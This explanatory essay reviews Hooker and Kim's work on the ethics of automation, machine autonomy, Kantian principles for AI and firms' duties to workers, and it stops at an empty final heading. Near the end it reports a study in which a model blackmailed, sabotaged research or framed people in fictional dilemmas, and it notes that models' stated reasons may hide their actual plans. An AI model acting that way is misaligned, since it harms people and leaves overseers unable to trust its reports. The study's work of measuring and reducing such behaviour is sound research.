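# John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim on the ethics of the fourth industrial revolution

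## What did Hooker and Kim ask about the fourth industrial revolution?

The fourth industrial revolution is a name for the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and connected devices, which follows earlier waves of steam power, electricity and computing. In 2019 John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, two business ethicists at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, published a book chapter, *Ethical Implications of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Business and Society*, on what the new technologies require of companies and the societies they operate in. They start from the rapid spread of automation through workplaces and ask what a business is for in a machine age.

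### The authors and the chapter

Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School of Business lists Hooker as an emeritus professor of business ethics and of operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like schedules and delivery routes. He holds doctorates in philosophy and management science, according to Porchlight's *About John Hooker*. Kim is an associate professor of business ethics at the same school, with a doctorate in business ethics and legal studies from the Wharton School. He has served on the committee of a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Tae Wan Kim*. In Carnegie Mellon University's video *AI Should Not Simply Mimic Human Behavior*, Kim says that "business ethics means AI ethics" now, because AI powers most business.

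The chapter fills pages 35 to 63 of the third volume of *Business and Society 360*, an annual series. The editors, David Wasieleski and James Weber, put it in the opening part, on the foundations of the field, although a chapter about robots would also have fit in the closing part, "New Frontiers". In *Business Ethics*, Wasieleski and Weber (2019) present the chapter as a review of the whole domain of business and society and an invitation to consider new business models. The literature had room for such a review. Kirsten Martin and her co-authors observed in the same year that many disciplines study the ethics of technology, but fewer scholars study the firms and managers who design and spread it.

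Emerald, the publisher, sells the full chapter, but anyone can read the abstract, section headings and index. These give the questions and topics but not the conclusions. Readers without the full chapter have to look for arguments in companion papers, some by Hooker and Kim and some by Kim with other co-authors, and the answers in those papers may differ from the chapter's.

### The questions

Hooker and Kim give four examples of automation: driverless cargo trucks, mortgage approvals by AI, paralegals based on machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer), and algorithmic managers (software that assigns or supervises people's work). The examples raise different worries. A driverless truck takes over a driver's job. A mortgage system makes an important decision about a customer, who may never meet anyone from the bank. An algorithmic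 manager replaces a worker's human boss, though the worker stays employed.

Most of the questions in the abstract concern work and the purpose of business. Hooker and Kim ask what business is for in the machine age, and whether profit maximization, stakeholder theory, or something else will serve society best in the coming decades.

Profit maximization is the core of the shareholder model, the view that a company exists to increase its owners' wealth. Its defenders, most famously the economist Milton Friedman, argue that managers work for the owners and should not spend the owners' money on other causes, which society can pursue through law and taxation. On this view, a haulage firm that can lawfully replace its drivers with cheaper machines has every reason to do so.

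Stakeholder theory, the main rival, holds that managers must serve or balance the interests of all the groups on which the company depends, normally employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as owners. On this view the drivers' interests count in their own right, and a manager who ignores them has done part of the job badly. Weighing those interests against lower prices for customers is a standing difficulty for the theory. It is also unclear what happens to the drivers' claim once the company no longer depends on them.

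Hooker and Kim then ask whether it is time for a new social contract between business and society. The idea comes from political philosophy, where writers such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke justified government by asking on what terms free people would agree to live under it. In the business version, society lets companies exist as legal persons, own property and hire people, and it may expect benefits in return. Nobody ever signed such a contract, but it can be used to test whether people would accept these terms if given the choice. If steady jobs were among the benefits that made the old terms acceptable, a company that needs hardly any workers has changed the bargain, and both sides have reason to reconsider it.

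Hooker and Kim also ask whether firms have a "natural duty" to offer employment. In moral philosophy, a natural duty, such as the duty not to be cruel, binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. A natural duty to offer employment would therefore hold even if society had never asked for jobs in return for anything. Without such a duty, a firm could still owe people work under a renegotiated contract.

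The section headings that Wasieleski and Weber give for the chapter show that these questions involve many practical issues. Hooker and Kim begin with the gig economy, where people take single tasks through platforms such as Uber and TaskRabbit. They then discuss technological unemployment (lasting loss of work because machines do it instead), inequality and possible remedies. The volume's *Index* (2019) lists universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and two existing cash programmes, the Alaska Permanent Fund and Brazil's Bolsa Família. It also lists worker-owned companies and the GNU project, whose volunteers write free software. The sections on work and these remedies take up pages 36 to 48, close to half the chapter.

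On **responsibility and dignity**, Hooker and Kim ask two questions in the abstract. Are existing concepts of responsibility and liability adequate for an age in which companies use autonomous robots as scapegoats? And how can people protect their humanity and dignity in a society that runs on algorithms? The first question is also an accusation, since they write as if companies already blame their machines. The headings connect both questions with explainable AI, meaning systems whose results people can understand, and with a right to explanation for people whom a system has judged. The social contract comes up again here too, as the index places "Kantian social contract thinking" on page 55, in the middle of the discussion of scapegoats.

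The last question, about **ethics for machines**, is whether we need to teach ethics to robots. The index lists two ways to do so, one based on human intuitions and one based on principles in the manner of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant is the central figure in deontology, the family of ethical theories that judge an act by the principles and reasons behind it, not by its results alone. If a sales manager lies about a product to close a deal, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, adds up the gains and losses for everyone affected. A deontologist asks whether the manager's reason for lying could still serve as a reason if everybody in the same position acted on it. It could not, because buyers would stop believing sales managers and the lie would stop working. Hooker and Kim both work in the deontological tradition, which suits their mixture of training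 because it turns part of ethics into a question about whether an agent's reasons are consistent.

### Why better engineering does not settle them

Hooker and Kim take their premise from Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist at Wharton. They quote his 2017 remark about a problem that "more sophisticated engineering cannot solve" and that calls for more sophisticated thinking about values.

The mortgage example shows what he means. Suppose a bank improves its system until it predicts almost perfectly which borrowers will default. The engineers have settled a matter of fact, but they have not settled whether the bank owes a rejected applicant an explanation or whether it may hold the applicant's neighbourhood against him, and greater accuracy would not help with either question. The World Economic Forum's article *The 4 big ethical questions of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* makes the same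 point about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Scientists may be able to estimate the risk, but science alone cannot determine how much risk to take.

An engineer could object that values are facts about people, and that a machine can learn them by watching what people choose. Kim describes this as the usual approach in AI, where researchers treat human values as a set of preferences that the machine observes and learns to satisfy. In a later paper with Donaldson, *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim and Hooker reply that this method risks deriving an "ought" from an "is", an error philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, since preferring something does not make it right.

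Engineering is still relevant, and the three authors want to combine ethical reasoning with empirical observation. A right to explanation, for instance, is worth little if nobody can build a system that gives usable explanations. The premise is best taken as the modest claim that technical knowledge can narrow a question of value, or show that some answers are impracticable, but still leaves a choice to make.

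### The phrase and its critic

ISACA's *Ethics and Morality in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* credits the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" to Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders together each year at Davos in Switzerland. The Forum made the phrase the theme of its 2016 meeting. Winfield, Michael and colleagues list other signs from that year that interest in the subject had spread beyond universities: the White House began a series of public workshops on AI, and a committee of the European Parliament published draft recommendations on civil law for robots.

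Jamie Morgan, an economist at Leeds Beckett University, distrusts the whole literature on the "fourth industrial revolution". Morgan (2019), in *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism*, traces the phrase's prominence to the Forum and to consultancies such as McKinsey, Deloitte and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which look for clients among the readers of their forecasts. He grants that nobody in this literature openly defends technological determinism, the view that technology sets its own course and society has to follow. But he finds a "quasi-determinism" in it, a background message that the future is on its way and people had better get used to it.

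In his account, much of that message comes from numbers. His chief example is a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Experts judged, yes or no, whether machines could take over the main tasks of each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then tuned an algorithm to reproduce those judgments and used it to assign a probability to the rest of the 702 occupations in their data. "High risk" means a probability above 0.7. The method leaves out new kinds of work, changes within existing jobs, and whether any employer will choose to install the machines. Frey and Osborne make no claim about that last question. Researchers writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks, only some of which machines might take over, and got an American figure of 9 per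 cent.

Morgan thinks both figures, including the 9 per cent, are falsely precise, because the outcome depends on investment, law and politics. Governments and central bankers nevertheless plan around such figures, and the usual advice that follows is for individual workers to retrain. Morgan contrasts two futures that are possible with the same machines, one in which capitalism denies work to the many and another in which the many are free from the need to work. He complains that the literature hardly considers the second.

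His case against the figures is strong, because a forecast that drops from 47 to 9 per cent when researchers relax one assumption mostly reflects that assumption. His claim that the forecasts make the public anxious and passive is less well supported, because he relies on reports, policy papers and speeches without tracing their effect on what people believe.

Some of this probably applies to Hooker and Kim. They use the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" in their title and treat rapid automation as a fact. The *Index* has entries for McKinsey and for the Oxford programme on future technology, under whose name Frey and Osborne issued their study, and both point to page 41, where Hooker and Kim discuss lost jobs. So they seem to have drawn on the forecasts that Morgan attacks, although an entry for the "Luddite fallacy" (the supposed mistake of thinking that labour-saving machines reduce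 employment overall) suggests that they also discussed the opposing view.

Morgan's main criticism doesn't apply to Hooker and Kim. Morgan, who published three months after them, objects to treating the social outcome as given and leaving workers to adapt, but Hooker and Kim's questions only make sense if somebody can decide the outcome. Asking whether firms have a duty to hire would be pointless if technology alone fixed how many people they hired. That duty would also fall on companies, whereas the retraining advice puts the burden on employees. Even the use of the technology seems open to choice, since one heading contrasts automation with augmentation, in which machines assist workers instead of replacing them. The chapter's last heading, "Reinventing Business", is not far from the rethinking of capitalism that Morgan wants.

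### The companion papers

The arguments appear in four papers. In 2018 Kim and Hooker presented *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES). Their aim was a machine ethics not based on intuition. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, a 2019 article for *AI Magazine*, Hooker and Kim argue that ethics is part of autonomy, not a restraint from outside. Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, a professor of operations management at Tepper, wrote the paper on lost work, so its claims about corporate purpose are theirs and not Hooker's. The 2021 paper with Donaldson is about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values.

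| Date | Authors | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kim and Hooker | Can machine ethics rest on something firmer than human intuitions? |
| 2019 | Hooker and Kim | Would a truly autonomous machine be free of ethics, or bound by it? |
| 2019 | Kim and Scheller-Wolf | If machines leave many people without work, what happens to meaning in their lives, and what should companies be for? |
| 2021 | Kim, Hooker and Donaldson | How can designers build valid ethical principles into AI, and what part should observed facts play? |

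## Why do they say that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical?

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim deny that a robot could be autonomous first and ethical later, which people assume when they ask whether they need to teach ethics to robots. If ethics is part of autonomy, a machine that behaved unethically would not be autonomous, however little control people had over it.

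### Autonomy and independence

The argument depends on an unusual meaning of "autonomous". Most writers on AI use the word to mean working without human control, which Hooker and Kim call independence. In a widely cited 1996 definition, Franklin and Graesser describe an autonomous agent as one that senses its environment and acts on it "in pursuit of its own agenda". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig link autonomy to rationality in passing in their standard textbook, but they also settle on independence. California's Senate Bill 1298, which told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for self-driving cars, likewise defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a human operator".

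Hooker and Kim agree that independent machines can be dangerous. A caregiver robot with orders to make dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave. But they object to calling such machines "autonomous." A child who answers "5" to "What is 2 + 2?" and defends this as his autonomous choice has misunderstood the word, and they think a student who calls harming the innocent her autonomous choice makes the same mistake. The comparison assumes that reason can establish answers in ethics as it does in arithmetic, which Hooker and Kim have to show in the rest of their argument.

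### The argument step by step

For Hooker and Kim, an action is behaviour that can be explained both by its causes, such as nerves and muscles in a person or circuits in a machine, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only causes, because nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito weighed up its hunger and decided to bite. A hiccup also has only causes, but someone who holds her breath to stop the hiccups is acting, since she can say that she had heard it works and thought it worth a try.

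This double explanation is meant to address an old worry about free will. Brain scans can detect a decision to move a finger a few seconds before the person makes it, so physical causes seem to leave no room for choice. Hooker and Kim reply that behaviour can have causes and still be a choice, provided the agent also has reasons for it. The idea goes back to Kant, and later philosophers developed it into dual standpoint theory. Hooker and Kim admit the theory may not fully solve the problem of free will. They don't defend it in full, but invite readers to accept it and see what follows.

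The core argument then runs as follows:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The claim that ethics consists of conditions of coherence needs the most support. Hooker and Kim derive it from the universality of reason, which means that whether reasons justify an act cannot depend on who has them. Anyone who considers convenience a good enough reason to lie must accept that it is good enough for everyone, which makes the lie self-defeating, like the sales manager's. The resulting generalization principle requires an agent to be rational in believing that its reasons are consistent with everyone who shares them acting the same way.

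The principle allows some lies. Employees in an Amsterdam office building told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was, although the family was hiding in the building. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but they would still learn nothing from the answers, so the principle allows this lie.

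### The principle in symbols

In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues write the principle in quantified modal logic, which has symbols for "everyone" and for what is possible. They start from an action plan, C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a). Here a is the agent, C(a) stands for the agent's reasons and A(a) for the action. The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons as justifying the action. It does not mean that the action follows logically from them. The plan is generalizable only if this is true:

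◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀x | for every agent x |
| C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) | agent x takes reasons C as justifying action A |
| ∧ | and |
| C(a) ∧ A(a) | the reasons apply to agent a, and a takes the action |
| P(...) | it is physically possible for everything in the brackets to be true together |
| ◇ₐ | agent a can rationally believe what follows; rationality does not require a to deny it |

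A plan passes the test if the agent can rationally believe that everyone could have the same plan while the agent's reasons still apply and the agent still acts on them. A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone stole for those reasons, the shop would install security, and he could no longer get away with it.

Suppose a designer gives a self-driving ambulance the plan "if siren and lights would get the ambulance there sooner, use them", which applies even when there is no emergency. If all ambulances followed this plan, other drivers would learn to ignore them. The siren and lights would then no longer save time, which was the reason for using them, so the plan fails.

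A designer could try to evade the test by writing many narrow instructions. One might cover only non-emergency patients travelling between two particular addresses, by a set route, between nine and ten in the morning. So few trips would meet these conditions that drivers would behave as before, and each instruction, tested alone, would pass. Hooker and Kim answer that the designer's real reason is still to save time, and that the test should be applied to the general plan behind all these instructions.

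Hooker and Kim had explained how to find that general plan a year earlier, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They imagine an ambulance driver who switches on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If he would also do it when late to collect his children from day care, his reason is simply that he needs to be on time, and the boss is not part of it. Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly.

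### Other people's plans

The autonomy principle forbids an agent to adopt an action plan if it must rationally believe that the plan interferes with another agent's ethical action plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. The argument for it again relies on the universality of reason. If I override your plan for certain reasons, you could have the same reasons to override mine. I would then be endorsing interference with my own decisions or, as Hooker and Kim put it, deciding not to do what I decide to do.

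Because plans have conditions, the principle allows some use of force. Suppose you plan to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming, and a robot pulls you back from a car you haven't noticed. The robot has not interfered with your plan, because you planned to cross only if no cars were coming. It may also stop you from stealing a phone, because it does not have to respect an unethical plan. But it may not lock you in a closet to stop you from cheating on your taxes, since that would also prevent you from doing many things you are entitled to do.

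In the hardest example, a nursing-home robot offers a patient her medication, and she refuses it and does not want the staff to know. Michael and Susan Anderson, pioneers of machine ethics, trained a program on ethicists' judgments in such cases. It scores each option on harm, benefit and autonomy, and here respect for autonomy outweighs a small medical benefit, so the robot does not tell the staff. Hooker and Kim object that the weight of autonomy would have to grow with the number of people who gain from violating it. If a company could benefit one person by giving false evidence against an innocent manager, scoring the wrong done to her at −2 would be enough to prevent it, but if 10,000 people would benefit, the score would have to be −10,001.

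In Hooker and Kim's view, telling the staff does not violate the patient's autonomy. It doesn't force her to take the drug or stop her from doing anything she plans to do, and her wish for secrecy is a desire, not an action plan. However, missing the drug might leave her disoriented, and the staff might keep disoriented patients indoors, away from the busy streets. If she has a coherent reason to go out anyway, reporting her interferes with her plan, so the robot may do it only if she agreed to such reports when she voluntarily entered the home. For that consent to be real, she must have understood the consequences and had realistic alternatives.

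I expect many doctors to reject the first answer, because they think a patient's privacy matters even when none of her plans depend on it.

The case depends on a fine distinction between a plan and a desire. Hooker and Kim consider a patient who plans not to tell the staff herself, and they rightly note that the robot's report does not interfere with this plan. They do not consider a patient who plans to keep her refusal private.

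The utility principle requires an agent to choose, from the actions that pass the other two tests, one that it can rationally believe will create at least as much total expected utility as any alternative. Utility is whatever the agent is rationally committed to valuing for its own sake, such as happiness, and the total includes everyone the action affects.

### What observation is for

Ethical theory cannot tell a designer whether drivers would ignore overused sirens. When Kim and colleagues put the ambulance plan into the formula, they get a test proposition, a factual statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. Observation or machine learning can then show whether it is true. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) suggest polling people on whether a thief could still get away with theft if everyone stole. They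 concede that popular opinion can be irrational and is only a first approximation to what one can rationally believe.

Popular attitudes can also change which action is right. In some countries, drivers expect cars to push in from side streets without waiting for a gap, and they allow for it. Elsewhere, the same move could cause a crash. A designer who applies the utility principle therefore needs to know the local custom, though a practice isn't right just because it is customary.

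The norms a machine learns from behaviour depend on whose behaviour it observes. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. They suggest that it might have learned to jostle if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. The trainers avoided this by choosing well-behaved pedestrians, so they had already applied an ethical standard of their own.

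People often ask Hooker how logical rules can deal with exceptions. He answers in a position paper for a 2024 workshop, published in the proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, eds., 2024). He writes that the generalization principle assesses an action together with its rationale, which includes the circumstances. Lying to protect a hidden family and lying to close a sale are different plans, so a rule against the second needs no exception for the first. Hooker would also keep the test propositions out of the machine's own rules and have a separate system evaluate them offline.

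### Does the argument work?

Hooker and Kim accept that poor reasons can still explain an action. Someone who avoids a safe bridge because an old accident makes her nervous there is acting on a coherent rationale. A shoplifter who wanted a watch and saw no guards has reasons that are just as easy to follow, and they seem to explain his theft. They fail only if we assume that everyone acts on them, and he knows that not everyone will.

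Hooker and Kim reply that the assumption is not a prediction, because treating reasons as a justification means treating them as a justification for everyone. This may show that the shoplifter cannot justify the theft, but the argument requires that his reasons fail even to explain it. The argument also oddly puts theft in the same class as hiccups, which makes it hard to see why anyone should blame the thief. The 2021 proposal does not need this step, because designers can use the generalization principle to reject bad plans even if people who follow them are still acting.

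The formula's test of physical possibility is too easy to pass. No law of physics prevents a shop from leaving its watches unguarded while everyone steals them, so read literally, the test permits shoplifting. Kim and colleagues avoid this by asking what shop owners would actually do. But in another example, where a driver brakes for a pedestrian with a second car close behind, they accept the braking because the second car might avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". The two examples use different standards of likelihood. Hooker's 2024 version drops the word "physically" and ties rational belief to the available evidence, but it still does not specify how likely an outcome has to be.

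Someone must also decide which description of a reason is right, and Hooker and Kim leave this to humans. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives an example of what can go wrong: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." The plan passes because few people have that name. The name seems morally irrelevant, but excluding it on those grounds requires an account of relevance, which Singh leaves to future work.

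Singh's own system goes further towards automation. Hooker and Kim borrow logical notation but do not build a proof system. Singh adds Kant's principle to a logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. Singh also makes the agent's goal a separate part of the plan, alongside the circumstances and the act. A plan fails if it would not achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. The program proves that lying is wrong but joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it. The proof assumes that nobody believes a statement that everyone lies about. Singh enters such facts by hand, while Kim and colleagues would check them by observation.

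Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an independent machine without coherent reasons shouldn't be called autonomous, and the machine stays as dangerous as before. Hooker and Kim expect the complaint that they have no engineering solution, and reply that the first step is a better concept of autonomy. A regulator could use this concept to decide whether to let a machine run unsupervised, by checking whether it can give and test reasons. But the concept doesn't make such a machine easier to build. The machine would have to form rational beliefs about the world and work out what would happen if everyone followed its plan. Hooker and Kim call this "extremely daunting" and think it may be possible only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. For machines that fall short, they apply the principles to the human designer, so in practice somebody does have to put ethics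 into the robot.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens doubts that anyone should build a Kantian machine. White reports his 2009 argument in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers fail to build one, their machines will always need human direction. If they succeed, they will have made a moral agent for their own purposes, and Kant forbids treating such an agent merely as a means. The machine would also deserve rights like a person's, which Tonkens assumes its makers do not want to grant. White accepts that consequence and argues for granting rights to machines of the right kind.

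Hooker and Kim say they are not implying that anyone can or should build autonomous machines, so they are not committed to the project that Tonkens attacks. But their principle protects the action plans of all agents, human or not. If a truly autonomous machine existed, it would be strange to sell it as a product, because its owner would presumably need its consent, or some other justification, before interfering with its ethical plans.

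### Rules and neural networks

Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions "must be rule-based", because it must consist of action plans. In 2021 they pointed to companies that were adding hand-written rules to self-driving cars. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which learn from examples and have no such list of rules to inspect. Hooker and Kim consider a network's output a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. But current models produce reasons in words, and there is now evidence that training on reasons affects what they do.

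In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested the model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and did better on a broader alignment assessment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which statement of intended behaviour they had been trained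 on beforehand.

These results support Hooker and Kim's emphasis on reasons over imitation, but they count against the claim that the software must consist of rules. They do not show that the models have reasons in Hooker and Kim's sense, because Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives the user, which may not be what produced the behaviour.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives reasons for caution on both points. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. A model's stated reason may therefore leave out part of its plan, and anyone who applies the generalization principle to that reason may be testing the wrong plan.

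## Do firms owe people work when machines can do it?

Companies act on plans too, so Hooker and Kim's principles can test a manager's decision to replace workers as well as a robot's behaviour. In their chapter, they ask whether firms have a natural duty to offer employment. The fullest published argument about what companies owe to people without work is in a 2019 *Journal of Business Ethics* article by Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, which Martin, Shilton and Smith (2022) reprinted in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*.

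Kim and Scheller-Wolf argue that managers should think now about how much to automate and what kinds of automation to choose. They do not say that a firm must hire any particular person. Governments may be able to repair some of the damage, but Kim and Scheller-Wolf think this does not entitle firms to cause it.

### A society with little paid work

Kim and Scheller-Wolf start by imagining the United States in the 2040s, with only 35 per cent of working-age people in paid jobs. When they wrote, the figure was about 60 per cent. They read the forecasts as predicting a net loss of about half of these jobs, which would leave 30 per cent in work, and they add five points to accommodate sceptics. In this imagined society, the government taxes the large profits of automated companies and pays everyone a basic income. They suggest $12,500 a year for each adult, in 2017 dollars, and a quarter of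 that for each child.

The forecasts that Kim and Scheller-Wolf cite do not support a net loss of half of jobs. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent leaves out new kinds of work, and a McKinsey figure of 45 per cent refers to activities within jobs, not whole jobs. Kim and Scheller-Wolf say they are not trying to predict how many jobs will disappear, so the error does not defeat their argument about what would follow if many did, but it does make that future look closer than the evidence warrants.

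Economists still disagree about whether machines will leave too few jobs for people, and Scripter (2026) leaves the question open in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* Scripter quotes a 2021 forecast by David Autor and his co-authors that industrialized countries will have more job openings than workers to fill them over the following two decades. Daniel Susskind, by contrast, expects machines to take over one task after another until there are more people than jobs.

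Office work may be less safe than older forecasts suggested. A 2016 White House report, which Kim and Scheller-Wolf cite, put the probability of automation at 0.83 for jobs paying under $20 an hour and 0.04 for jobs paying over $40. But Scripter reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could automate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A Stanford study from the same year found signs that AI was already displacing entry-level workers. Scripter also cites the economists Tyson and Zysman, who expect there to be enough jobs in future but doubt that enough of them will be good. If they are right, work could lose much of its meaning even without mass unemployment.

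### Why a basic income might not be enough

Kim and Scheller-Wolf argue that even if basic income worked, meaning would still be missing. They call this problem the axiological challenge, after axiology, the philosophical study of value. They take no side in the debate over basic income itself.

Hooker and Kim take their theory of meaning from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks that a life has meaning when a person engages with something worth engaging with. Both the engagement and the objective worth are necessary. If engagement were enough, people could live perfectly meaningful lives inside Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which gives its users any experience they want. Objective worth is not enough either. Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, would be doing something worthwhile if his boulder secretly generated green electricity.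 But he would still think his labour pointless, and most people would hesitate to call his life meaningful.

Kim and Scheller-Wolf argue that an activity is objectively worthwhile if it meets standards that nobody could reasonably reject. The standard they choose is contribution, which means the activity regularly lets people develop as agents and do some good for society together with others.

Paid work often meets this standard. A junior employee at a pharmaceutical company helps to supply medicine on a scale she could never manage alone, and few occupations do more for public health than refuse collection. Work also involves making and keeping promises, and demands the sustained effort that builds skill and character. Kim and Scheller-Wolf add that managers owe their staff reasons to obey, so that employees get practice in judging reasons. Good managers give such reasons, but employees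 get no such practice from an algorithmic manager that assigns tasks without explanation.

Kim and Scheller-Wolf accept that some jobs are exploitative and that people can live meaningfully without a job. They compare work to exercise, which is good for people who do it properly and can harm those who do not. They claim that, for very many people, paid work is the best available way to contribute.

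Kim and Scheller-Wolf's argument depends heavily on using contribution as the standard for meaning. They say games add meaning only if they serve self-development and the good of society. Someone who thinks playing chess beautifully is worthwhile in itself could reasonably reject that, and would then have less reason to fear a world of leisure.

### Can people find meaning elsewhere?

John Danaher, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), gives the main objection. He argues that nothing about paid work makes it the only source of excellence, social contribution, community or status. People already find these in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would find more if they did not have to spend so much time earning money. Danaher also thinks work is bad for people on the whole, so automation could free them from it.

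Unpaid care is the hardest case for Kim and Scheller-Wolf because, as they concede, a parent at home contributes to society. They reply that the jobless would still lose "an entire class" of opportunities, and that it is irresponsible to romanticize what remains. They also cite studies in which unemployment makes other parts of life worse, so that people without work get less out of their free time.

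Those studies are weak evidence about the 2040s. They describe people who are out of work while most others have jobs, and who have usually lost income too. Shame and poverty could explain much of the effect. The business ethicist Joanne Ciulla argues that the effect exists only in cultures that revolve around work. Kim and Scheller-Wolf agree, but doubt that a culture can change so deeply in two decades while the jobless still see other people going to work.

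A 2023 reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics* treats mass unemployment as a danger to the whole culture. Paid work divides the week from the weekend, gives schooling much of its purpose, and shapes the common idea of a successful life, even for people who do not earn. The reply compares this with the experience of the Crow people of North America, who lost the buffalo hunt and intertribal warfare when they moved to a reservation. Their idea of a good life depended on these activities, so they also lost the standards by which they had judged themselves. On this view, mass unemployment would cause a crisis of intelligibility, in which people no longer know what it means to live well. Some jobs would survive, unlike the hunt, but an ideal that only a few people can reach would not help the rest.

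Scripter agrees that the loss would be serious but thinks that Kim and Scheller-Wolf misdescribe it. They accuse their opponents of romanticizing leisure, which suggests that the opponents merely overrate it. Scripter thinks that even people who see leisure accurately could suffer a loss that leisure cannot make up for, because their identities and projects have a history. For example, a translator who has given thirty years to her craft would not get it back by joining even a very good choir.

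Scripter's argument answers Danaher better than the studies of unemployment do, since it does not require leisure to be worth less than work. It also fits a story Kim tells in Falk (2020), *Meaning of Life and Purpose of Business Analyzed in Study*, about his father, who had enough money when he retired but still went through a crisis of meaning. However, the argument concerns a transitional period, when many people have built their lives around work and many others still have it. It gives firms a reason to slow the change for people with careers, but much less reason to provide jobs for a later generation that has grown up with other projects.

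### What companies are for

Anyone who predicts that machines *will* do a job because they *can* is assuming that companies cut costs whenever possible. Kim and Scheller-Wolf point out that this unstated premise is the shareholder model, on which companies exist to enrich their owners. Whether companies should behave this way is a separate question, which they call the teleological challenge, from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose.

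A defender of the shareholder model can reply that efficient companies make society richer, but this does not meet the challenge, because the imagined society is already rich. The defender can also say that unemployment is the government's business, as long as firms obey the law and do not deceive anyone. Kim and Scheller-Wolf call this view "absurd". They add that libertarians, who would normally defend it, value people's freedom to shape their own economic lives, which gives them a reason to worry about an economy that shuts most people out.

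Hooker and Kim don't give enough support for their charge that firms *cause* the problem. A company that dismisses its drivers has taken something from them, but a company that never hired anyone has not obviously harmed the people it did not hire. Calling their joblessness a cost that the company imposes on society assumes that they had some claim to a job.

Stakeholder theory, under which managers should balance the interests of everyone the company depends on, looks more promising, but its usual definitions of a stakeholder don't fit this case. If a stakeholder is anyone the company affects, then every job seeker is one, but so is almost everybody else, and managers can't use the definition to decide whose interests should come first. If stakeholders are those without whose support the company would cease to exist, people it never employs don't qualify. Managers can count these people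 as part of the local community, but normally give the community less weight than employees or investors.

On a leading version of the theory, fairness requires that stakeholders benefit according to what they contribute. As machines take over, workers contribute less, so their claims shrink just when they most need them. Kim and Scheller-Wolf argue that managers will not solve the problem by delaying automation out of kindness, because competitors who automate will undercut them. The gap in the theory will matter most if AI takes over entry-level work, since a graduate who cannot find a first job has never been any firm's employee.

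Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, treats lasting, large-scale, involuntary unemployment as a structural injustice, a harm that arises from many people's ordinary actions without any one of them being at fault. On his view, everyone who helps to keep the process going, including businesses, has a responsibility to improve things in future. Wong also notes that some people benefit from unemployment, citing an estimate by Jaravel and Sager that trade with China gave American consumers about $411,000 in purchasing power for each job it displaced, in industries that paid about $40,000 a year. Those gains could have compensated the workers who lost their jobs, but those workers were unlikely to be the main beneficiaries.

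Wong's account fits automation better than the claim that each firm causes the harm. The firm's obligation is also weaker on his account, because he allows other duties to outweigh this responsibility.

### The corporate agora

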